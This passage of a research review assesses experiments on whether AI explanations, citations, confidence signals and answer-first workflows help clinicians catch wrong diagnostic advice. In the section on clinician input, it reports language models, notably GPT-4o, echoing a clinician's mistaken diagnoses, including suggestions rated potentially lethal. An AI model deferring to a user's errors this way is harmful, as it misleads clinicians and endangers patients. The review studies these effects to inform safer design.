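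Rationales did less well for skin disease. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran experiments with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or text from a language model. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), the physicians did best with the prediction alone. Every kind of explanation improved the lay people's accuracy, largely because it made them defer to the AI. However, the lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

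An earlier melanoma experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that adding explanations to predictions raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the tool. But according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the 116 participants diagnosed the same 15 lesions three times, always first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with its explanation as well. People may well feel surer about a lesion the third time they see it, even without an explanation.

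### Feature lists and treatment choices

Clinicians can take in a highlighted region more quickly than a list of reasons, which they have to read. In a 2023 mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, readers opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where one was available, most often before looking at the AI's suggestion. They kept it open for an average of 13% of the examination time. They looked at a further panel of "case attributions" for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

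In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested a feature list on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor set doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's suggested doses alone, or the AI's suggested doses with a list of the patient data that had most influenced the AI's suggestion.

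The AI's suggestion alone moved fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors without advice had prescribed, compared with 85 ml an hour when the feature list was added. The vasopressor shift was the same either way. The list therefore had almost no effect on how strongly the advice influenced doctors on average. Experts do not agree on the right doses in sepsis, so the experiment could not measure whether the prescriptions got better or whether the list helped doctors tell good suggestions from bad ones.

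These doctors rated the lists about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and several commented that the listed variables made little physiological sense. The average shift in dose barely changed, though one might expect strange reasons to make doctors more cautious. Doctors who found the lists more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely either. Nagendran and colleagues propose that the suggestion alone may already have had its full influence, or that doctors soon settled into a habit of using or ignoring the list.

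An experiment on antidepressants, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, did have a standard for right and wrong, because five specialists in psychiatric drugs scored the options for each written case. The researchers then showed clinicians a recommendation for the highest-scoring drug, the lowest-scoring drug, or none, and varied the form of explanation. Nagendran and colleagues report that the explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice.

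Feature lists have another weakness when a tool lacks important information. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The tool estimates how severe the COVID-19 will be but doesn't account for cancer emergencies. The researchers gave 23 healthcare professionals five cases with the tool's score, then five with the score, a plot of earlier patients and a SHAP feature list. In each set, one patient needed admission because of complications after chemotherapy, but the tool recommended discharge. To catch the error from the list, a clinician would have to notice that it left out cancer emergencies.

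The explanations did not significantly change participants' trust, satisfaction or understanding of the tool. Wysocki and colleagues report less automation bias with explanations, but also more over-reliance and confirmation bias among some participants. Both observations are weak evidence, because each condition had only one wrong recommendation, the two concerned different patients, and everyone saw the cases in the same order. One error may have been easier to spot than the other.

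### Why some experiments found a benefit

The disagreement between the experiments with the clearest designs looks less puzzling when we consider what each one compared, its error rate and its readers.

| Experiment | Compared with plain advice? | How often the advice was wrong | Readers | Effect of the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, respiratory failure | Yes | Half the AI cases used a biased model | Hospital clinicians | No significant protection from bias |
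| RSNA, chest X-rays | No | 2 of 8 films | Radiologists and other physicians, mostly trainees | Boxes beat similar cases when the advice was right |
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | Yes | Never | Radiologists and other physicians | Significant gain for non-radiologists only |
| Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, brain scans | Yes | 20% of scans | Radiologists and novices | Less rejection of right advice |
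| Xu and colleagues, skin disease | Yes | In some cases | Primary care physicians | Best results without a rationale |
| Nagendran and colleagues, sepsis doses | Yes | No agreed right answer | Intensive care doctors | No added influence |

Studies with no arm that gives advice alone are easy to misread as evidence for rationales. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared AI predictions with the Centor score, a standard clinical checklist. Every AI prediction came with some supporting information, so the improvement in the title could have come from better predictions alone. A drawback was that clinicians recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of negative cases when they saw a feature list, compared with 30% when they saw the Centor score.

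A radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), has a similar problem. Readers saw a heat map first and then the AI's verdict. When the AI was right, they improved significantly after seeing both. This isn't evidence that the heat map helped, because the verdict alone might have produced the same gain.

The results also depend on how often the tool's advice is wrong. A rationale that only makes clinicians more compliant will look excellent with a tool that is always right and poor with one that is wrong half the time. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting separately how often clinicians adopt correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice. Few of these experiments allow that, because the clinicians usually did not answer the same case before seeing the advice.

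Less expert readers make more mistakes that a good tool can correct, which probably explains much of the gain among Gaube and colleagues' non-radiologists. They are also less able to recognise when a tool gives a bad reason. Orson Xu, who led the dermatology study, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead.

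The type of task may matter as much as any of this. The rationales that helped mostly pointed to something readers could then see for themselves, such as a broken rib or a small bleed, much like the route in Fok and Weld's maze. Readers needed a pointer less with the skin images, because the lesion was usually in plain view and the hard part was naming it. In the sepsis and antidepressant experiments, clinicians could confirm the listed facts and still not know whether the treatment was right. This pattern fits the verification argument well, though none of these experiments was designed to test it.

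It would also be risky to expect the same benefit from any tool that highlights part of an image. In the Prinster experiment, radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison films, taking care to make them look like the work of a high-performing system. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation, likewise used explanations that researchers wrote for a fictitious AI. Writing the explanations themselves lets researchers control exactly what clinicians see, but software often produces vaguer maps that can mark the wrong place. A hospital considering such a tool would need to test it with the maps the software generates.

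## Randomized experiments with language-model rationales and citations

Language models explain their answers in ordinary prose, so clinicians do not have to interpret a patch of colour or a ranked variable. This could make bad reasons easier to catch or wrong answers more persuasive, and the results of recent experiments appear to conflict on which effect is larger. Radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed more cases correctly than colleagues who saw a shorter answer, but primary care physicians assessing skin conditions gained less from a written explanation than from a prediction alone. Both results are less firm than they first appear, which makes them easier to reconcile.

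### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of almost 14 years in medicine. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A case had about 55 words of description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologist typed in a diagnosis instead of picking one from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The rest saw output from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, in one of three forms:

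- a short answer naming one diagnosis, averaging 63 words (24 radiologists)
- a differential diagnosis, which lists five possible conditions from most to least likely with a comment on each, averaging 209 words (30 radiologists)
- a chain of thought arguing step by step for one diagnosis, averaging 189 words (23 radiologists)

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer, though the 95% confidence interval for the second difference (0.3 to 14.2) only just excludes zero. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

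GPT-4 often added a brief reason to the short answer, even though the prompt asked only for a diagnosis, so the 7.2-point difference does not quite measure the effect of showing reasons versus showing none. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and masses in her liver. The short answer listed these findings and suggested a cancer that had spread from the eye. The chain of thought reached much the same diagnosis under six headings, most of which repeated the case description. Both groups therefore saw a reason for this diagnosis, but one group saw a much longer version.

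A bigger problem is that the model gave better answers in the chain-of-thought group. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its explanation. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases (80%) when it had to reason and in 15 (75%) when it only had to name a diagnosis. Radiologists entered the model's diagnosis about 90% of the time when it was right and about 30% of the time when it was wrong. Turning one wrong answer into a right one would therefore add between 1 and 4.5 percentage points to the group's average accuracy, even if radiologists were no better at judging the advice. The exact gain depends on how often those who rejected the wrong answer found the right one themselves.

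Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways and got different results. A regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured the chain of thought. They also compared the groups on only those cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these cases with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the short answer, and the chain of thought had no significant advantage. This comparison could easily have missed a real benefit, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases and scores that high leave little room for improvement. But it controls for the extra right answer more directly than the regression does, because every group saw the same cases with advice of the same quality.

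Other adjustments also weakened the result. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the gap between the chain of thought and the short answer was no longer significant (P = 0.081). The gap fell to 2.5 points when they adjusted for decision time and text length, although that adjustment is debatable because a chain of thought is long by design.

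The table gives the share of decisions in which radiologists entered the model's diagnosis, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. For the differential diagnosis, this means the diagnosis at the top of the list.

| Model's diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | Chain of thought | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
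| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | No such cases | 63.3% |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

The table suggests that the chain of thought made right diagnoses more convincing but did little to help radiologists catch wrong ones. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis just as often with the chain of thought as with the short answer, though they should have followed it less often if the reasoning exposed errors. Whether the reasoning was correct also seemed to matter little, since the chain-of-thought group accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained a mistake. The two formats differed most when a right diagnosis came with a wrong explanation. The rows cover different cases, and some probably cover only one or two, so no single cell is strong evidence.

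The table shows a clearer risk with the differential diagnosis, because radiologists who saw the list entered its top diagnosis in 80.0% of decisions where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Such a list looks cautious because doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest, however, that five named options look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others. Another possible reason is that the top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the chain of thought, and some of the additional errors may have been near misses. The list put metastatic carcinoma first for the woman with the blind eye, who had a melanoma of the eye.

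Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful. In every group they did less well than the model alone.

### Written explanations for skin conditions

In Spitzer's experiment, the answer could change along with the explanation. Xu and colleagues kept the answer fixed in their dermatology experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. An image classifier chose the diagnosis, regardless of which of the four displays a participant saw. In one display, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, wrote an explanation to justify the classifier's diagnosis but could not change it.

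The primary care physicians entered up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without any patient history. Without help, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The classifier was right on about 79% of the photographs. Seeing its prediction alone raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, while seeing the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The confidence interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better, so chance could easily account for it.

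Those figures are from the preprint. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two gains for the journal version and adds that the difference between them is not significant. The experiment gives no sign that written explanations made these physicians more accurate, but it does not show that the explanations did harm either.

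The apparent conflict with the radiology experiment is small, because a benefit of two or three points lies within both studies' intervals. Spitzer's interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points in favour of longer reasoning, and Xu and colleagues' runs from 20.7 points against a written explanation to 4.4 points in favour. The radiologists were also reading images within their own specialty, and their model gave one more correct answer when it reasoned.

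Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions had little effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever the display. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few right answers to lose. Only about half of them answered before seeing the AI, and each saw two or three photographs that the classifier got wrong. If their accuracy on those photographs was typical, they gave about 20 right answers across all four displays that a wrong prediction could have changed. That is far too few to show whether one kind of rationale protects physicians better than another.

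The physicians were also reluctant to accept good advice. With a classifier that was right on 79% of photographs, they put the right diagnosis first only about 33% of the time and included it among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time. Many apparently listed the classifier's suggestion below their own. A physician who hedges like this will look resistant to wrong advice even without recognising that it is wrong.

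Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

The lay people only had to tell melanoma from an ordinary mole, and the AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs they saw. Their results show how a rationale affects readers who have little medical knowledge to judge it with.

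| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A tool worth using should easily exceed that, but its remaining errors, including some missed melanomas, would be harder to catch.

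An explanation can describe a picture fairly well and still mislead. In one example, the classifier labelled an abnormal but benign mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the explanations, which more often cited real criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. When the AI was right, lay people did better with a poor written explanation than with a poor heat map or poorly chosen similar images, which suggests that they found the text persuasive whatever its quality.

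### Confidence and the order of advice

Written explanations did have one measurable advantage for the physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, written explanations still strengthened this correlation, while the other kinds of explanation weakened it. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians thought harder because they were wary of the language model. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

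Better-calibrated confidence could be valuable because a physician who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a dermatologist. However, only about 38 physicians saw each display, and calibration was one of many outcomes the researchers examined, so the finding needs repeating before a hospital relies on it. Written explanations and heat maps also raised the physicians' average confidence slightly, by 3.5 and 2.8 points, while the prediction alone had no significant effect on it. Neither written explanations nor heat maps made physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did.

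The experiment also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. The human-first groups gave their own answer and then saw the suggestion. The AI-first groups saw it from the start, answered, and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either physicians or lay people.

Xu and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to commit to an answer first, because seeing the AI's answer first seemed to make people more deferential. The largest increase among physicians, 19 percentage points, came with written explanations, and Columbia DBMI presents this as the exception to physicians' resistance to deferring. But about 19 physicians saw each combination of display and order, so the increase amounts to three or four people. The measure of deference is also poor. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if the AI was also right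 about every photograph that the participant got right. A physician who ignored the AI would therefore count as deferential if she did not know the two or three conditions that it had mislabelled. Asking clinicians to answer first may well be sensible, but these results provide little evidence for it.

### Explanations and agreement

*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), an older and much smaller study, tested more directly whether a written explanation changes a doctor's view of a fixed diagnosis. It used 500 entries from Russian medical records, each containing a patient's complaints and the treating doctor's diagnosis. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an earlier language model, to explain why the complaints fitted the diagnosis. Three experienced doctors then judged whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, first with the explanations and later, for nearly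 all the entries, without them.

The three doctors changed 160 judgements between the two rounds. In 125 of these, the doctor agreed with the diagnosis only when the explanation was shown. All three shifted in the same direction, and the change was statistically significant for each.

The study was not randomized, and the three reviewing doctors may have grown stricter by the second round. Greater agreement also can't be counted as an error here, because the treating doctors had met the patients and knew more than was in the complaints. Most of their diagnoses were presumably reasonable, and the explanations may have helped the reviewers see why. The experiment included no deliberately wrong diagnoses, so it could not show whether the explanations also increased agreement with those.

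It does show how unreliably doctors spot faults in this kind of text. When all three doctors accepted a diagnosis, at least two found an error in its explanation 5% of the time, and at least one did 30% of the time. Many of the concerns that only one doctor raised turned out to be valid. A medically trained member of the research team then reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had faulted and counted 24 instances of symptoms that the patient had never reported, twice as many as the doctors' comments had identified. Invented symptoms should be among the easiest errors to catch, since the reader only has to compare the explanation with a short list of complaints. Umerenkov and colleagues think their reviewer did better partly because the reviewer had more time for each case and was more familiar with the mistakes language models make.

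### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the reader can compare the tool's answer with a passage from a guideline or textbook. In the CORA study, physicians had to make this comparison before giving their final answer. They saw passages with relevant sentences highlighted and the names of the sources hidden, and marked whether each one supported CORA's answer. They were told to ignore whether they thought the answer was correct.

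Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by whether the physician had marked at least one passage as supportive.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 decisions (76.9%) | 17 of 50 decisions (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 decisions (34.8%) | 23 of 25 decisions (92.0%) |
| Net gain in right decisions | 93 − 15 = 78 | 17 − 2 = 15 |

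Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when there was no apparent support.

The net-gain formula gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter, if we assume for now that apparent support caused the entire difference in behaviour. Across the whole study, CORA could have corrected the physician in 171 decisions (*a*) and misled her in 48 (*b*).

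| | Corrections | Harmful reversals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every answer had seemed supported | 171 × 0.769 = 131 | 48 × 0.652 = 31 | 100 |
| As observed | 110 | 17 | 93 |
| If no answer had seemed supported | 171 × 0.340 = 58 | 48 × 0.080 = 4 | 54 |

On this assumption, apparent support would add 73 corrections and 27 reversals. That is a net benefit unless a reversal does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a correction does good. A hospital could reasonably judge the ratio to be higher or lower depending on the questions, since confusing two mild rashes does less harm than missing a skin cancer.

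The assumption is shaky, however, because the researchers did not randomize citation support; the physicians judged it themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already inclined to change her mind may have been more willing to judge that the passage supported the answer, despite the instructions. Some questions may also have had a wrong option so close to the right one that both the passage and CORA's answer looked convincing. In either case, some of the 15 physicians might have changed their answers even without a citation.

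The number of decisions is also very small. The confidence interval for resistance with apparent support runs from 17% to 53%, and if physicians had kept their answer in four more decisions, the estimate would have risen from 35% to 52%. The difference between the two groups is large enough that it is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is uncertain.

The study also does not show that citations improve decisions overall, because every physician saw CORA's answer with its sources and no group received the answer alone. The answers alone could have produced the entire rise in average accuracy, and some of the rise could have come from physicians looking at the question a second time.

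It was still reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to the citations. Three physicians rated the sources for 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority saw support and on 65.8% of the rest. If anything, physicians who disagreed with CORA and saw no support were too cautious. Among these disagreements, CORA was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25, leaving aside those where neither was right. Because the physicians mostly kept their own answers, they missed 33 chances to correct a wrong answer and avoided changing 23 right answers to wrong ones.

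A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when that fact was missing, since a source could not truly have supported a wrong answer. Citations may therefore make checking less easy than hoped. Software can highlight the relevant passage, but deciding whether it proves the answer may require much of the knowledge the physician was missing. The physicians in this study also had to read and rate every source before continuing, a step they could skip in a clinic.

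### Errors planted in the advice

The CORA study had too few wrong answers to measure their effect precisely. Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately adding errors to ChatGPT's recommendations in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan. The 44 participants had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary references. Half of the participants received unaltered recommendations, and the other 22 received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

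About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the main score fell by about 23 points on those cases, before adjustment.

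The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025), describes a main score that gives points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps. A physician who adopted faulty reasoning could therefore lose points in several places. The trial is relevant to written rationales because it measured whether physicians repeated bad arguments as well as bad conclusions.

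The trial's results could reflect ordinary misinformation rather than automation bias. People who receive false information from a source they have reason to trust will make more mistakes, whether the source is a program, a colleague or a textbook. The trial cannot rule out this explanation because both groups had ChatGPT and nobody received the same errors under a human name. Varying the label on the advice, as Gaube and colleagues did with chest X-rays, would have shown whether the automated source made a difference. The trial also had no group that worked unaided, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

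The objection is right about the label, but a wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much if misinformation caused it. The distinction matters more for prevention. If physicians defer specifically to software, training or warnings about AI might help, although 20 hours of training did not prevent the errors here. If they would have believed the same claims from anyone, they need a quick way to check the facts of the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a prompt to be more careful.

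The trial could not show whether the reasoning in the flawed recommendations made them more convincing, because no group saw the wrong diagnoses without it. Testing this would require planting the same errors with and without a rationale. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment for citations, pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only share their topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

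## Experiments on timing, confidence signals and other safeguards

With or without showing a tool's reasoning, a hospital can guard against wrong advice by changing when the advice appears or telling clinicians how far to trust it. In experiments, safeguards that make people warier of wrong advice tend to make them warier of right advice too.

### Making people think before they accept

Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI advice. They argued that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the tool is. To counter this, they proposed a step that forces people to consider the problem themselves before they can take the advice.

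In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised. Its errors came from missing the main ingredient, so participants could have caught them by comparing the list with the photograph. In the plain versions, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the forced-reflection versions, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing either.

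| | No AI | Plain versions | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection clearly reduced the harm from wrong advice, though people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people without AI did. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forced reflection lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Based on the table, accuracy on those meals was roughly 67% with forced reflection and 72% with the plain versions. The three kinds of forced reflection did not differ significantly from one another.

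Participants found forced reflection more complex to use. Those who liked and trusted a version more also did worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose a design based on staff preference might well pick the less safe one. Forced reflection may not help everywhere. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, cites work in which forced reflection made automation bias worse.

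The button in this experiment hid both the suggestion and the explanation, so the experiment did not test the more obvious design for a clinic, which shows the suggestion and offers the explanation on request. Such a button might change little, since readers in the mammography pilot opened the heat map in 83% of the cases that had one. Neither study shows whether clinicians decide better when they have to ask for the explanation.

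### Committing to an answer first

Clinical researchers have paid more attention to the version in which people answer first. It is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little from it. A radiologist who reads "fracture" before she looks at the film starts from that diagnosis. If she records her own reading first, she anchors on that instead, which should help her keep a correct reading but will also make her more likely to keep a wrong one.

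*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI tool's output. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs. For each of 33 possible findings, the tool showed its confidence and added a red triangle if the confidence was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses. Findings just below and just above 60% have almost the same confidence, so a jump in diagnoses at that threshold mostly reflects the triangle's influence. The jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and 11 points among those who recorded their own diagnoses first.

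Answering first therefore reduced anchoring considerably but did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. The next table covers the findings on which experts were most likely to agree.

| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they were real, answering first would raise overall accuracy only with a tool that was wrong more than a third of the time, and this one was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They also rated its advice less useful. But answering first took no extra time, as both groups spent about 190 seconds per image. Anchoring was minimal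 for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists were already thinking harder about those.

Doctors are sometimes more willing to change an answer they have committed to. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of eye images, trainees changed 75.4% of the preliminary decisions that conflicted with the AI's top prediction, and experts changed 42.6%. The veterinary radiologists would have had to reopen a list of 33 findings on every film, which may explain some of the difference.

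Committing to an answer first also doesn't guarantee that a doctor will keep it when it is right. Every physician in the CORA study answered alone first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also describes physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

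The most direct evidence that the order of judgment and advice matters comes from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomized experiment with 240 trainee teachers, in which half of the AI's recommendations were deliberately misleading. Those who made their own judgment first were less easily misled. In Xu's dermatology experiments, by contrast, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

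### A second opinion that compares its reasoning with the clinician's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate design on 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently and then compare its reasoning with the physician's in a table. The table listed each candidate diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and the evidence for and against it. The physician could then question the model before giving a final answer.

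The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw the model's analysis before they started. The 43 in the second-opinion group wrote their own answers and then pasted them into the system with the case. Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders marked the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers, before seeing the AI | 75% |
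| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders, AI first and physician first, improved on the physicians' own answers. The three-point difference between them was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a ten-point gap. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. This weakens the case for having clinicians answer first, though it would make sense if the model was usually right and answering first made physicians slower to accept its advice.

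In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and nearly all the decreases were one point out of four. The trial provides little evidence about resistance to wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the model made few. It also had no group that saw the model's analysis without the comparison table. Everett and colleagues credit their design because an earlier trial, with the same cases and an unmodified GPT-4, found no significant benefit. But physicians in the earlier trial had less experience with such tools, with 32% using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in this one.

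Answering first also created a problem that does not arise with an image classifier. Physicians in the second-opinion group had to give the model their diagnoses, which influenced its supposedly independent list. In a sample of cases, that list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen them. A physician may therefore be reassured by the AI's agreement when it has only repeated what she told it.

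*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases, with and without notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. The notes reduced the rate at which models listed the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters thought could kill the patient.

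Telling the models that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in all three models tested this way. A simpler precaution would be to save the model's analysis before giving the model the clinician's answer. The model might still defer to the clinician in the discussion afterwards, since Lopez and colleagues found that even otherwise resistant models were vulnerable to misleading arguments.

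### Telling clinicians how reliable the tool is

Forced reflection applies equally to good and bad advice. A signal that varies by case could in principle do better by making clinicians cautious only when the tool is likely to be wrong. An overall accuracy figure cannot do this because it is the same for every patient.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) makes this case to a medical audience with a study of 272 people. The participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians, and they guessed whether strangers earned more than $80,000 a year (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Predictions*). An AI system that was right on 80% of the cases helped four of the five groups.

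| What participants saw | Average share of right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |

Only the groups in the last two rows did significantly better than people without AI. To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to sort cases by where the first model tended to go wrong, then showed how often the first model had been right in each set of cases.

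The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these eight so that the signal, either similar-case accuracy or a confidence score, was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in four. Compared with showing only the answer, a low signal reduced the odds that people followed the wrong answer by 45% for similar-case accuracy and 39% for the confidence score. A high signal raised the odds by 88% for similar-case accuracy and nearly tripled them for the confidence score.

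When the AI was wrong but confident, similar-case accuracy misled people less than a confidence score did, but the difference was not significant, and people still did worse than with no signal at all. Gurney and colleagues describe similar-case accuracy as especially valuable in such cases, which overstates these results. Participants also found out after every guess whether they had been right, which would have helped them learn what the signals meant. Clinicians seldom get such quick feedback.

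Qazi's follow-up trial tested the idea on 72 AI-trained physicians, who worked through six written cases. The nudge combined the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence rating for each case, so comparing it with no nudge cannot show which of the two matters.

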